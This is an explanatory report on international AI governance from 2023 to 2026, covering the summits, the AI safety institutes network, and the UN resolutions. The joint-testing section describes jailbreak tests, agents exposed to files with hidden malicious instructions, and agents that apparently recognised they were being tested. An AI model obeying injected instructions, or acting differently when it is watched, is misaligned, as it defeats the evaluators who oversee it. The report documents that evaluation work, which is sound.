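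At the summit, France, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria also founded a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared data, open models, computing power, audits and training. It is meant to connect existing public and private projects. The signatories also recognised the need for a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs.

Energy was on the agenda of an AI summit for the first time. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets and policy, announced that it would open an observatory on AI and data centres on 10 April. A separate Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

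Counts of the countries that signed the main Paris statement vary. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gave 58, but one published list contains 57 different countries, with Estonia listed twice. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gave 61, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The published list includes China, India, Brazil, Canada, Japan and all 27 EU members, along with some companies and civil society groups. It does not include the United States or the United Kingdom. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all signed at Bletchley, are also missing, although some of them may be in the count of 61.

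### Why the United States and the United Kingdom declined

The US government declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentioned reports that US officials had raised concerns about the wording, which reportedly referred to "sustainable and inclusive AI".

Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the clearest evidence of the US government's thinking. According to Reuters, he said "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and that his subject was AI opportunity. The Los Angeles Times reported in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) that he warned "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. The speech explains why the administration would dislike a text about global governance, but in the quoted remarks Vance does not identify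 a sentence in the statement that it could not accept.

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement but did not sign because it found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought the text did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. A spokesperson gave these reasons at the time, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a government minister in the House of Lords, repeated them in a letter and added that the UK had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

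The two governments' stated complaints were therefore nearly opposite. Vance objected to regulation that went too far, while the UK wanted more detail on governance and security. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with.

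The wording of the Paris statement partly supports the British explanation. It does not mention national security, and its passage on governance mostly calls for reflection and dialogue. But a year later the UK signed the New Delhi declaration, which is no stronger on either point, and this time the United States signed too. This makes the official reasons less convincing as a full explanation, though it does not prove that the UK was following the US in Paris.

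### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The declaration by the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. For each theme, governments took note of or recognised voluntary projects, such as a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions.

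The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It also omits "sustainable" and "inclusive", which US officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. Under the heading of secure and trusted AI, the governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. A platform called the Trusted AI Commons is to collect tools, benchmarks and good practices for anyone to use.

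The New Delhi declaration won endorsements from more countries than any earlier summit declaration. India first counted 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The list published with the declaration has 87 countries, plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel endorsed the declaration. It probably gained such broad support because it requires so little of its signatories.

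Companies also made two new promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments: to publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that participants had discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

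Money was much more prominent than at Bletchley. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology in the country over two years. The largest pledges Nolan listed came from two Indian conglomerates and run for much longer, with Reliance promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Some policymakers felt the event was often more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

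### Did the summits move from safety to investment and access?

The main texts can be compared by the risks they name, the promises they contain and who is supposed to act on them.

| Text | Risks named | Main promises | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI; cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation; also bias and privacy | Shared scientific understanding; national policies | Governments, with a special responsibility for developers |
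| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Few specifics | Support for safety institutes and compatible rules | Mainly governments; developers have a "particular responsibility" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Help with chemical and biological weapons; evading human oversight | Work on proposals for risk thresholds before Paris; shared testing guidelines | Governments, with companies and researchers |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Severe risks, which each company defines | Thresholds, published frameworks and a halt in extreme cases | Companies |
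| Paris statement, 2025 | Threats to information integrity; inequality, market concentration | Public-interest platform; work on energy and jobs | Governments and volunteer partners |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None in detail; general references to security and energy demand | Voluntary platforms, principles and guides | No clear assignment; industry is to lead voluntary measures |

Both the risks governments described and the commitments they made show the move away from frontier safety. They were more precise about risks at Seoul than at Bletchley, describing particular capabilities that would be dangerous. They dropped those descriptions at Paris, and in New Delhi they expressed only a general interest in security. At Seoul they also had a deadline for work on thresholds, but their practical projects at the next two summits were mostly about access, energy, skills and science.

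However, access was on the agenda from the start. At Bletchley, governments supported capacity-building in developing countries and wanted to narrow the digital divide. In Seoul, they gave innovation and inclusivity the same formal standing as safety. The Paris summit then focused mainly on these broader aims, while work on frontier safety continued in the network of safety institutes and in Bengio's report.

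The claim about investment fits the events better than the texts. None of the governments' declarations commits a country to spend a particular sum, and the billions announced in New Delhi came mainly from companies. The business announcements may still have affected what people thought the summit was for, since they were far more concrete than anything in the declaration.

The hosts had their own reasons for broadening the agenda. In the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, the Seoul organisers said that the leaders' session would deepen the consensus on safety and also cover innovation and inclusivity. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, also wanted to share the country's experience with low-power AI chips, which could reduce AI's energy use.

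French organisers saw AI as a question about the future of whole societies. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for systems that "serve everyone", come under inclusive governance and preserve sovereignty. France and India also prepared for Paris through a governance working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, which met over seven months. The group looked for consensus on subjects from technical standards to safety frameworks, according to Singh and Verdier in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. India's main aim in New Delhi was to spread AI resources so that the technology could "reach everyone in society", as Vaishnaw put it in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

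These are serious reasons, especially for countries that use AI but have little influence over how companies build it. For many of them, the cost of computing power or a model that works poorly in the local language is a more immediate problem than a laboratory's risk threshold. But governments could have broadened the agenda to include access and still published the threshold proposals they had planned in Seoul, or explained why they had been unable to agree on them.

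### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are using AI for the prosperity of all and encouraging trustworthy, responsible and safe use, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. In August 2026 the government chose Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the European particle physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

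Swiss ministers have so far described their aims in general terms. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, wants developing countries to take part and wants AI governance to be "operational", with closer links between rules, science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

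## What does the network of AI safety institutes do?

While the summits moved on to access and investment, ten of the governments involved kept working on how to test advanced AI models. They do this through a network of public institutes that has run three joint tests and published one guide for evaluators. In December 2025, its members removed "safety" from its name.

### Why governments built their own institutes

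Governments agreed at Bletchley on outside testing of AI models, which required people who could run the models and design tests for them. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was the first such body and started with £100 million in funding, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The United States, Japan and Singapore soon followed, and the EU set up an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council.

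If these institutes worked separately, their results would be hard to compare. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU addressed this in an annex to the Seoul Declaration. The annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), lists possible joint steps, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, and creating tests. The leaders described a network as a "shared ambition" but set no date, budget or structure for it.

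The United States did most of the organising. In September 2024 it announced the initial members, which did not include Germany or Italy, although both had signed in Seoul. Kenya was included although it had not signed, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

The US government hosted the launch of the network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 and became its first chair. The meeting covered AI-generated content, the testing of large general-purpose models and risk assessment, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). TIME reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told participants it was not smart to advance AI "as quickly as possible, just because we can".

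### Members and mission

The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A member can take part through any office with a government mandate to work on AI safety and evaluation, so it does not need a body called a safety institute.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work:

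- **Research:** study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** develop common best practices, possibly through joint tests and by sharing the results of national ones.
- **Guidance:** find shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret test results.
- **Inclusion:** share information and tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

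All four descriptions contain the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member decides for itself how much to share.

### Why China and India are outside

Neither founding text gives a reason for China's absence. Most members had signed the Statement of Intent, but China had not. China also had no national counterpart to the institutes until February 2025, when it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) during the Paris summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls CnAISDA China's "self-described counterpart" to the institutes. Tsinghua University describes it as an alliance of existing organisations, including Tsinghua itself, Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. At its launch it had named no director, and outsiders could not tell how it would operate, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI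 safety institute?*

China's lack of a single institute probably doesn't fully explain its absence from the Network, since the Network accepts other kinds of government office. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, treated China's inclusion as an open question in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The US position has since made Chinese membership less likely. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US standards agency NIST gave countering "authoritarian influence" as one aim of American participation.

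India signed the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement on 22 May 2024 but not the leaders' Statement of Intent from the day before. It announced its own safety institute in January 2025, two months after the Network launched, and was still not a member in July 2026. There is no known official reason.

### What the joint tests found

The members have run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test models rather than to judge particular ones.

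| Published | Models | Tasks | Institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and attempts to get round safeguards, in ten languages | Singapore (lead), Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom |
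| July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models, one of them open | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore (lead), Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| July 2025: cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking challenges | United Kingdom (lead), EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them |

The United States is missing from the lists of participants in the 2025 exercises, although the cybersecurity tests used some software from its institute.

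In a pilot exercise from November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that its developer, Meta, lets anyone download. On the maths problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US institute scored it at 96.4% and the UK institute at 94.8%, but Singapore's first result was 89.9%. Their engineers compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how much text the model could write and how the software picked out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

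For the reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent more time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, the model scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in the UK's. If a regulation had set the pass mark at 80, the same model would have passed in the US and failed in Singapore and the UK.

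The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to help design such tests, and they made language the subject of their next exercise.

In February 2025, the institutes tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside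 English, although English scored below several other languages on privacy. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

The institutes also had a third AI model grade the same answers to see whether software might replace human reviewers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, most often by accepting an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about DNA testing a named man's lock of hair. The tested model mentioned legal concerns but also explained that the hair needed its root. Because of the warning, the AI grader accepted an answer that the human reviewer rejected for its advice.

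Literal translation caused other problems. Canada's reviewers found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* did not test copyright protection in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired. Vij and colleagues recommended adapting prompts to each culture and running each test several times, though most of their own results came from a single run.

In July 2025, the network's members published their third joint testing exercise to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They tested AI agents that had tools such as email or a web browser. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but involved a file with hidden malicious instructions or information that the agent was supposed to keep private.

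*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported an average pass rate of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. These figures do not measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools incorrectly. In English, such execution failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. The AI graders were less reliable than they had been with chatbots, disagreeing with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and language.

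Some agents also appeared to detect that the situation was artificial. One followed an instruction to create a fake identity and apply for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly". An agent that detects a test may behave differently in real use, so the institutes recommended more realistic tasks and tools.

In the cybersecurity tests, the choice of challenges affected success more than any setting the institutes varied. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), led to almost no additional successes. One model did worse when the testers made its output more random, while the other model's results hardly changed. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Some scores may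 therefore have been too low, and the institutes advised checking that every task can be solved before relying on the results.

Some members have since worked in pairs. In January 2026 the South Korean and Singaporean institutes published a test of whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office tasks (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

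### Why "safety" left the name

The British and US institutes, which had led the first exercise with Singapore, changed their names before the Network did. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mandate to develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. The institutes in Singapore, Canada and Australia still have "safety" in their names.

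The Network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. They confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a way to help the science of testing keep pace with the technology. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

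There is some evidence that the change was a retreat from safety. In 2024 the members wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and "minimize harm". The announcement of the new name does not mention risk, and it describes public trust as a way to encourage adoption and create jobs. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement on testing and five open questions. Governments founded the group to study risks, so it is surprising that one of the open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* is as basic as whether evaluators should use a risk model, which is a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm.

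The other reading is that the members chose a name that fitted work they could do together. Their joint exercises had concentrated on methods from the beginning and were not limited to safety, since in November 2024 the institutes were testing a model on school maths. Governments can agree on how to run a fair test even when they disagree about regulation. This may have helped keep the United States involved, since NIST now says that its work in the Network should promote innovation and "reflect American values".

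The new name describes the joint exercises more accurately than the old one did, but it suggests a less ambitious role than the Statement of Intent, in which governments had considered monitoring AI incidents and sharing information about the risks of particular models. The joint exercises and the guide that followed them did not set up a system for either.

### The first best-practice guide

The members met in Seoul in July 2026, during the International Conference on Machine Learning, and completed their first guide at about the same time. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for governments or businesses, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers, and builds on draft guidance from NIST.

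The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators:

1. Decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure.
2. Choose existing tests that suit this purpose, avoiding any that are too easy to separate the best models or whose questions may have been in the training data.
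3. Divide the questions into separate groups. As a starting point, evaluators might explore with two to five questions, use 70–80% to improve their instructions and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score.
4. Start with small runs to catch errors, and repeat each question to see how much the answers vary.
5. Compare a sample of the software's grades with human judgements.
6. Keep full records, including the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and the instructions.
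7. Read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or knew it was in a test.

Evaluators divide the questions to avoid inflating the score. If they keep rewriting their instructions until a model does well on certain questions, the result shows how well the instructions fit those questions, and the model may do worse on new ones. Several of the other recommendations match problems that came up in the joint exercises, such as AI graders that missed harmful advice and small differences in settings that changed the scores.

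The guide does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also omits red-teaming, agents, and studies of how a model tends to behave or how much it helps people do things they could not otherwise do. Many of the dangers that ministers described in Seoul in 2024 fall into these categories. For example, to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator might need to compare people working with and without the model. The members started with automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run these first, and plan to focus particularly on agents in future guidance.

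### What the Network cannot do

The Network has no regulatory power, so it cannot make a company submit a model for testing or delay a release. The EU's AI Office helps enforce the AI Act, but its authority to do so comes from EU law.

The Network also has no publicly known budget of its own. At the launch, delegates pledged $11 million for research on protecting people from fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The pledge did not cover a permanent staff, and joint work still depends on the time and computing power each institute can spare.

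Each government's access to the newest models depends on what it can arrange with developers. In autumn 2024 the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The UK was then moving away from requiring developers to hand over models for testing, according to Hersey's *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (2024). The Network's joint exercises, which were separate from the US and UK test, mostly avoided the access problem by using models that anyone can download. A member without its own arrangement with a developer may therefore be able to test a new frontier model only after its public release.

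## What did the US-led and China-led General Assembly resolutions of 2024 say?

The network of institutes has ten members, while the UN General Assembly includes all 193 UN member states. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on civilian AI, both without a vote. The United States led the work on resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March, and China led the work on resolution 78/311, adopted on 1 July.

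### The US-led resolution, March 2024

The draft of 11 March, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024), had 55 sponsors, including every G7 member as well as Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Another 68 countries, including China and India, had joined by the day of adoption, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), bringing the total to 123.

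The US-led resolution was the General Assembly's first on AI. Its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law.

The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, introduced the text and warned that AI-generated content could damage political debate in a year when more than half of the world's people would elect their leaders. She also described AI as a way to catch up on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 targets that UN members set for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education. American diplomats had consulted more than 120 countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Thomas-Greenfield listed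 earlier work that the resolution built on, including the Bletchley Declaration, the Hiroshima Process and the OECD principles, but did not include China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

A UN resolution opens with a preamble, which gives the background, and continues with numbered operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants. This one has 13 operative paragraphs. In the longest, the Assembly encourages governments to take 17 kinds of action, such as:

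- promoting ways to identify, test for and reduce risks before anyone deploys an AI system
- letting users and outsiders report flaws, misuse and incidents
- helping people to recognise AI-generated content, through watermarks or labels where feasible
- protecting personal data and copyright
- explaining automated decisions to the people they affect, and offering human review or redress
- studying how AI affects jobs and helping workers who lose out

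The Assembly also calls on governments to help developing countries with internet connections, skills, funding, data and computing power. It encourages companies to obey the law and follow the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

The Assembly's firmest request is that states "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to those rights. It does not name any such systems, so each government decides which of its own, if any, to stop using.

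According to the journal's note, the Assembly set goals and principles but created no rules and no process for drafting a treaty. Mexico, which was not a sponsor, asked to explain its position after the adoption. The Assembly's president refused because the meeting had already moved on to another agenda item, so the record does not show whether Mexico had reservations.

### The China-led resolution, July 2024

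China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), is narrower and deals almost entirely with help for developing countries. China held four rounds of consultations with other governments, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

The draft of 25 June had 28 sponsors, all of them developing countries. The UN General Assembly's final list of sponsors has 143 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Russia.

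China's representative told the Assembly that developing countries could not yet fully benefit from AI and that the digital divide was still widening, according to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. He added that AI systems should be reliable and help protect human rights.

The resolution has 15 operative paragraphs, most of them about who should help and how. The Assembly encourages governments to include AI in their national development plans. It asks wealthier countries, and developing countries that can afford it, to offer more training, policy advice, research cooperation and joint laboratories. It also asks UN agencies to provide help that fits each country's needs, and international financial institutions to contribute. It sets no funding target.

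The Assembly's most specific request was for the UN Secretary-General to report on the obstacles that developing countries face, with recommendations, during the session that began in September 2025. He had to do this "within existing resources", meaning without extra money.

### How the two texts compare

| Subject | US-led resolution 78/265 | China-led resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The main theme, with detailed measures for testing, reporting and oversight | Uses the same phrase but lists few safety measures |
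| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Rights "must be respected", with no request to stop using any system |
| Capacity-building | One long paragraph, with mentions elsewhere | The subject of almost the whole text |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Markets | Fair and non-discriminatory conditions, within a paragraph on companies and competition | Fair and non-discriminatory conditions, in a separate paragraph |
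| Role of the UN | Helps states to reach a global consensus on trustworthy AI | Important in AI capacity-building, and central in development cooperation generally |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Follow-up | No report of its own | Report by the Secretary-General |

In the first operative paragraph of each resolution, the Assembly resolves to bridge AI and other digital divides "between and within countries". Both resolutions present AI mainly as a means of reaching the Sustainable Development Goals. Neither text mentions biological weapons or models that escape human control, although these were among the main concerns at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Most governments in the Assembly had more immediate reasons to care about access to AI than about these risks.

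On safety, the China-led resolution borrows from the US-led one. Their preambles define trustworthy AI in almost the same words, as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive. But the US-led resolution's definition also includes "privacy preserving", while the China-led resolution does not mention privacy at all.

The two resolutions differ less on technology transfer than the reputations of the United States and China might suggest. In the US-led text, the Assembly calls for "urgently mobilizing" such transfers to developing countries. Both texts require the technology's owner to agree to the terms. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that the United States understood this condition to mean "a voluntary basis", so it was not promising to share anything.

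Both resolutions also support a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The American text places this phrase between passages on companies' legal duties and on opportunities for small businesses, while the Chinese text makes it a separate appeal to the whole international community. On the day the Chinese resolution was adopted, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the wording to criticise a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The rule would restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu said that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

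Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but the "central and coordinating role" that China's resolution supports is in development cooperation. In the American text, the Assembly acknowledges that the UN "uniquely contributes" to consensus on trustworthy systems, which comes closer to giving the UN a part in setting expectations for AI.

Both governments left military AI for other talks. Thomas-Greenfield hoped the negotiations would be a model for discussing the responsible military use of AI. The United States was already seeking support for such use through its own political declaration. Fu said China broadly supported other countries' plans for an Assembly resolution on military AI.

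### Why each government could support the other's text

China could accept the American text because much of it covered subjects China wanted to promote, such as aid to developing countries and a role for the UN. The text also did not interfere with China's domestic policies. It refers to states' "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches", which allows for both China's rules on what chatbots may say and lighter regulation elsewhere. The request on human rights was harder for China to welcome, but nobody could enforce it.

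The China-led text was similarly easy for the United States to support. It reaffirms the American resolution by name and repeats its main phrase. It also protects intellectual property, describes the proposed laboratories, funding initiatives and cooperation frameworks as voluntary, and creates no new body for members to fund. The text required nothing of the United States, and opposing it would have meant voting against help for poor countries.

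### Were the resolutions rival bids for leadership?

Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called the Chinese resolution the latest step in a "tug of war" between the US and Chinese governments. It described the text as largely symbolic, mattering mostly for its implications for the contest over who would write the rules for AI. ABC News described both governments as determined to shape the technology's future but cooperating on these first steps.

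The lists of original sponsors support the idea of rivalry. The United States had its main allies and a broad group of partners as original sponsors. China had a smaller group, with Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela but no G7 member. Only four countries, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia, were on both lists.

The final lists of sponsors overlapped heavily, with 104 countries sponsoring both resolutions, though India sponsored only the American text and Russia only the Chinese one. China also sponsored the American resolution, signing up at the last minute, according to Bloomberg News.

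China had already called for everyone to share the benefits of AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its draft resolution could still look like a reply to the American resolution, which had passed three months earlier. China submitted the draft four days after the US Treasury announced its investment rule, but the rule is unlikely to have prompted it, because China's rounds of consultations would have taken longer than that.

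Officials on both sides talked about both leadership and cooperation. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution*, Sullivan (2024) linked the American effort to Biden's aim of "restoring our American leadership at the United Nations". Fu called China's resolution "great and far-reaching", but he also described the two texts as complementary, with the American one "more general", and thanked the United States for its positive role.

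The two governments therefore seem to have competed more for credit and the attention of developing countries than over the content of the rules. A state can follow both resolutions. The competition still affected the agenda, because the country that drafts a resolution chooses which subjects to focus on and which get a single paragraph. China chose to focus on development aid rather than safety testing, and 142 other countries co-sponsored its resolution.

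### The Group of Friends and later resolutions

China did more than the United States to build on its resolution. It launched an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, then worked with Zambia to start the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan had set up a similar group for the Hiroshima Process seven months earlier.

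The group held its first meeting at UN headquarters in New York on 3 December 2024. Representatives of more than 80 countries, not all of them necessarily members, attended, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia among the attendees.

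China proposed the group as a way to carry out the resolution and the action plan, but the group also had a political purpose. In proposing it, China rejected the use of "a single set of values" as the only standard for AI governance, according to Lingua Sinica, which tracks Chinese diplomacy on AI. Lingua Sinica also notes that "friendship" in the Chinese Communist Party's diplomatic language usually implies that partners will accommodate China's core interests. Zambia's role makes the group look less like a Chinese bloc, since Zambia was also an original sponsor of the American resolution.

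The group has continued to meet, including around the UN's annual science and technology forum in May. More than 120 representatives attended its meeting on 5 May 2026, where the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, spoke, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation in AI* (2026). Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, argued that developing countries should base their AI work on their own national priorities, according to *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026), published by Zambia's mission to the UN.

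The Assembly linked AI to development again in July 2025, when it adopted a resolution introduced by Tajikistan on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia. By then the United States had a new administration, and its representative rejected the paragraph reaffirming the 2030 Agenda, the UN plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals. He called it incompatible with American sovereignty, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments, Civil Society Participation*. The stated purpose of the United States' own AI resolution, adopted sixteen months earlier, was to make progress on the same agenda.

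## How did the UN come to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance?

The two resolutions of 2024 set out what the General Assembly wanted from AI, but they did not create a regular meeting for governments to discuss it. The advisory board that Guterres had announced in July 2023 proposed a dialogue in September 2024, and the Assembly agreed to start one the same month. Governments then spent eight months of 2025 negotiating the terms of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

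### What the Advisory Body proposed

Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members did not represent their employers or governments. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reflects a majority view, so no member had to endorse every point. It argued that the world had many documents and discussions about AI, but none that were both global and comprehensive.

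They made seven recommendations, the second of which was a "policy dialogue" twice a year, held alongside existing UN meetings. One meeting could concentrate on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would use part of each session to present their national approaches, and companies and civil society groups would contribute to the rest. The dialogue would have four purposes:

- sharing good practices in AI governance that support development and human rights
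- building common understandings of how to carry out governance measures, so that national systems work together more easily
- letting governments volunteer information about serious AI incidents that their own agencies had struggled or failed to handle
- discussing the reports of a new scientific panel

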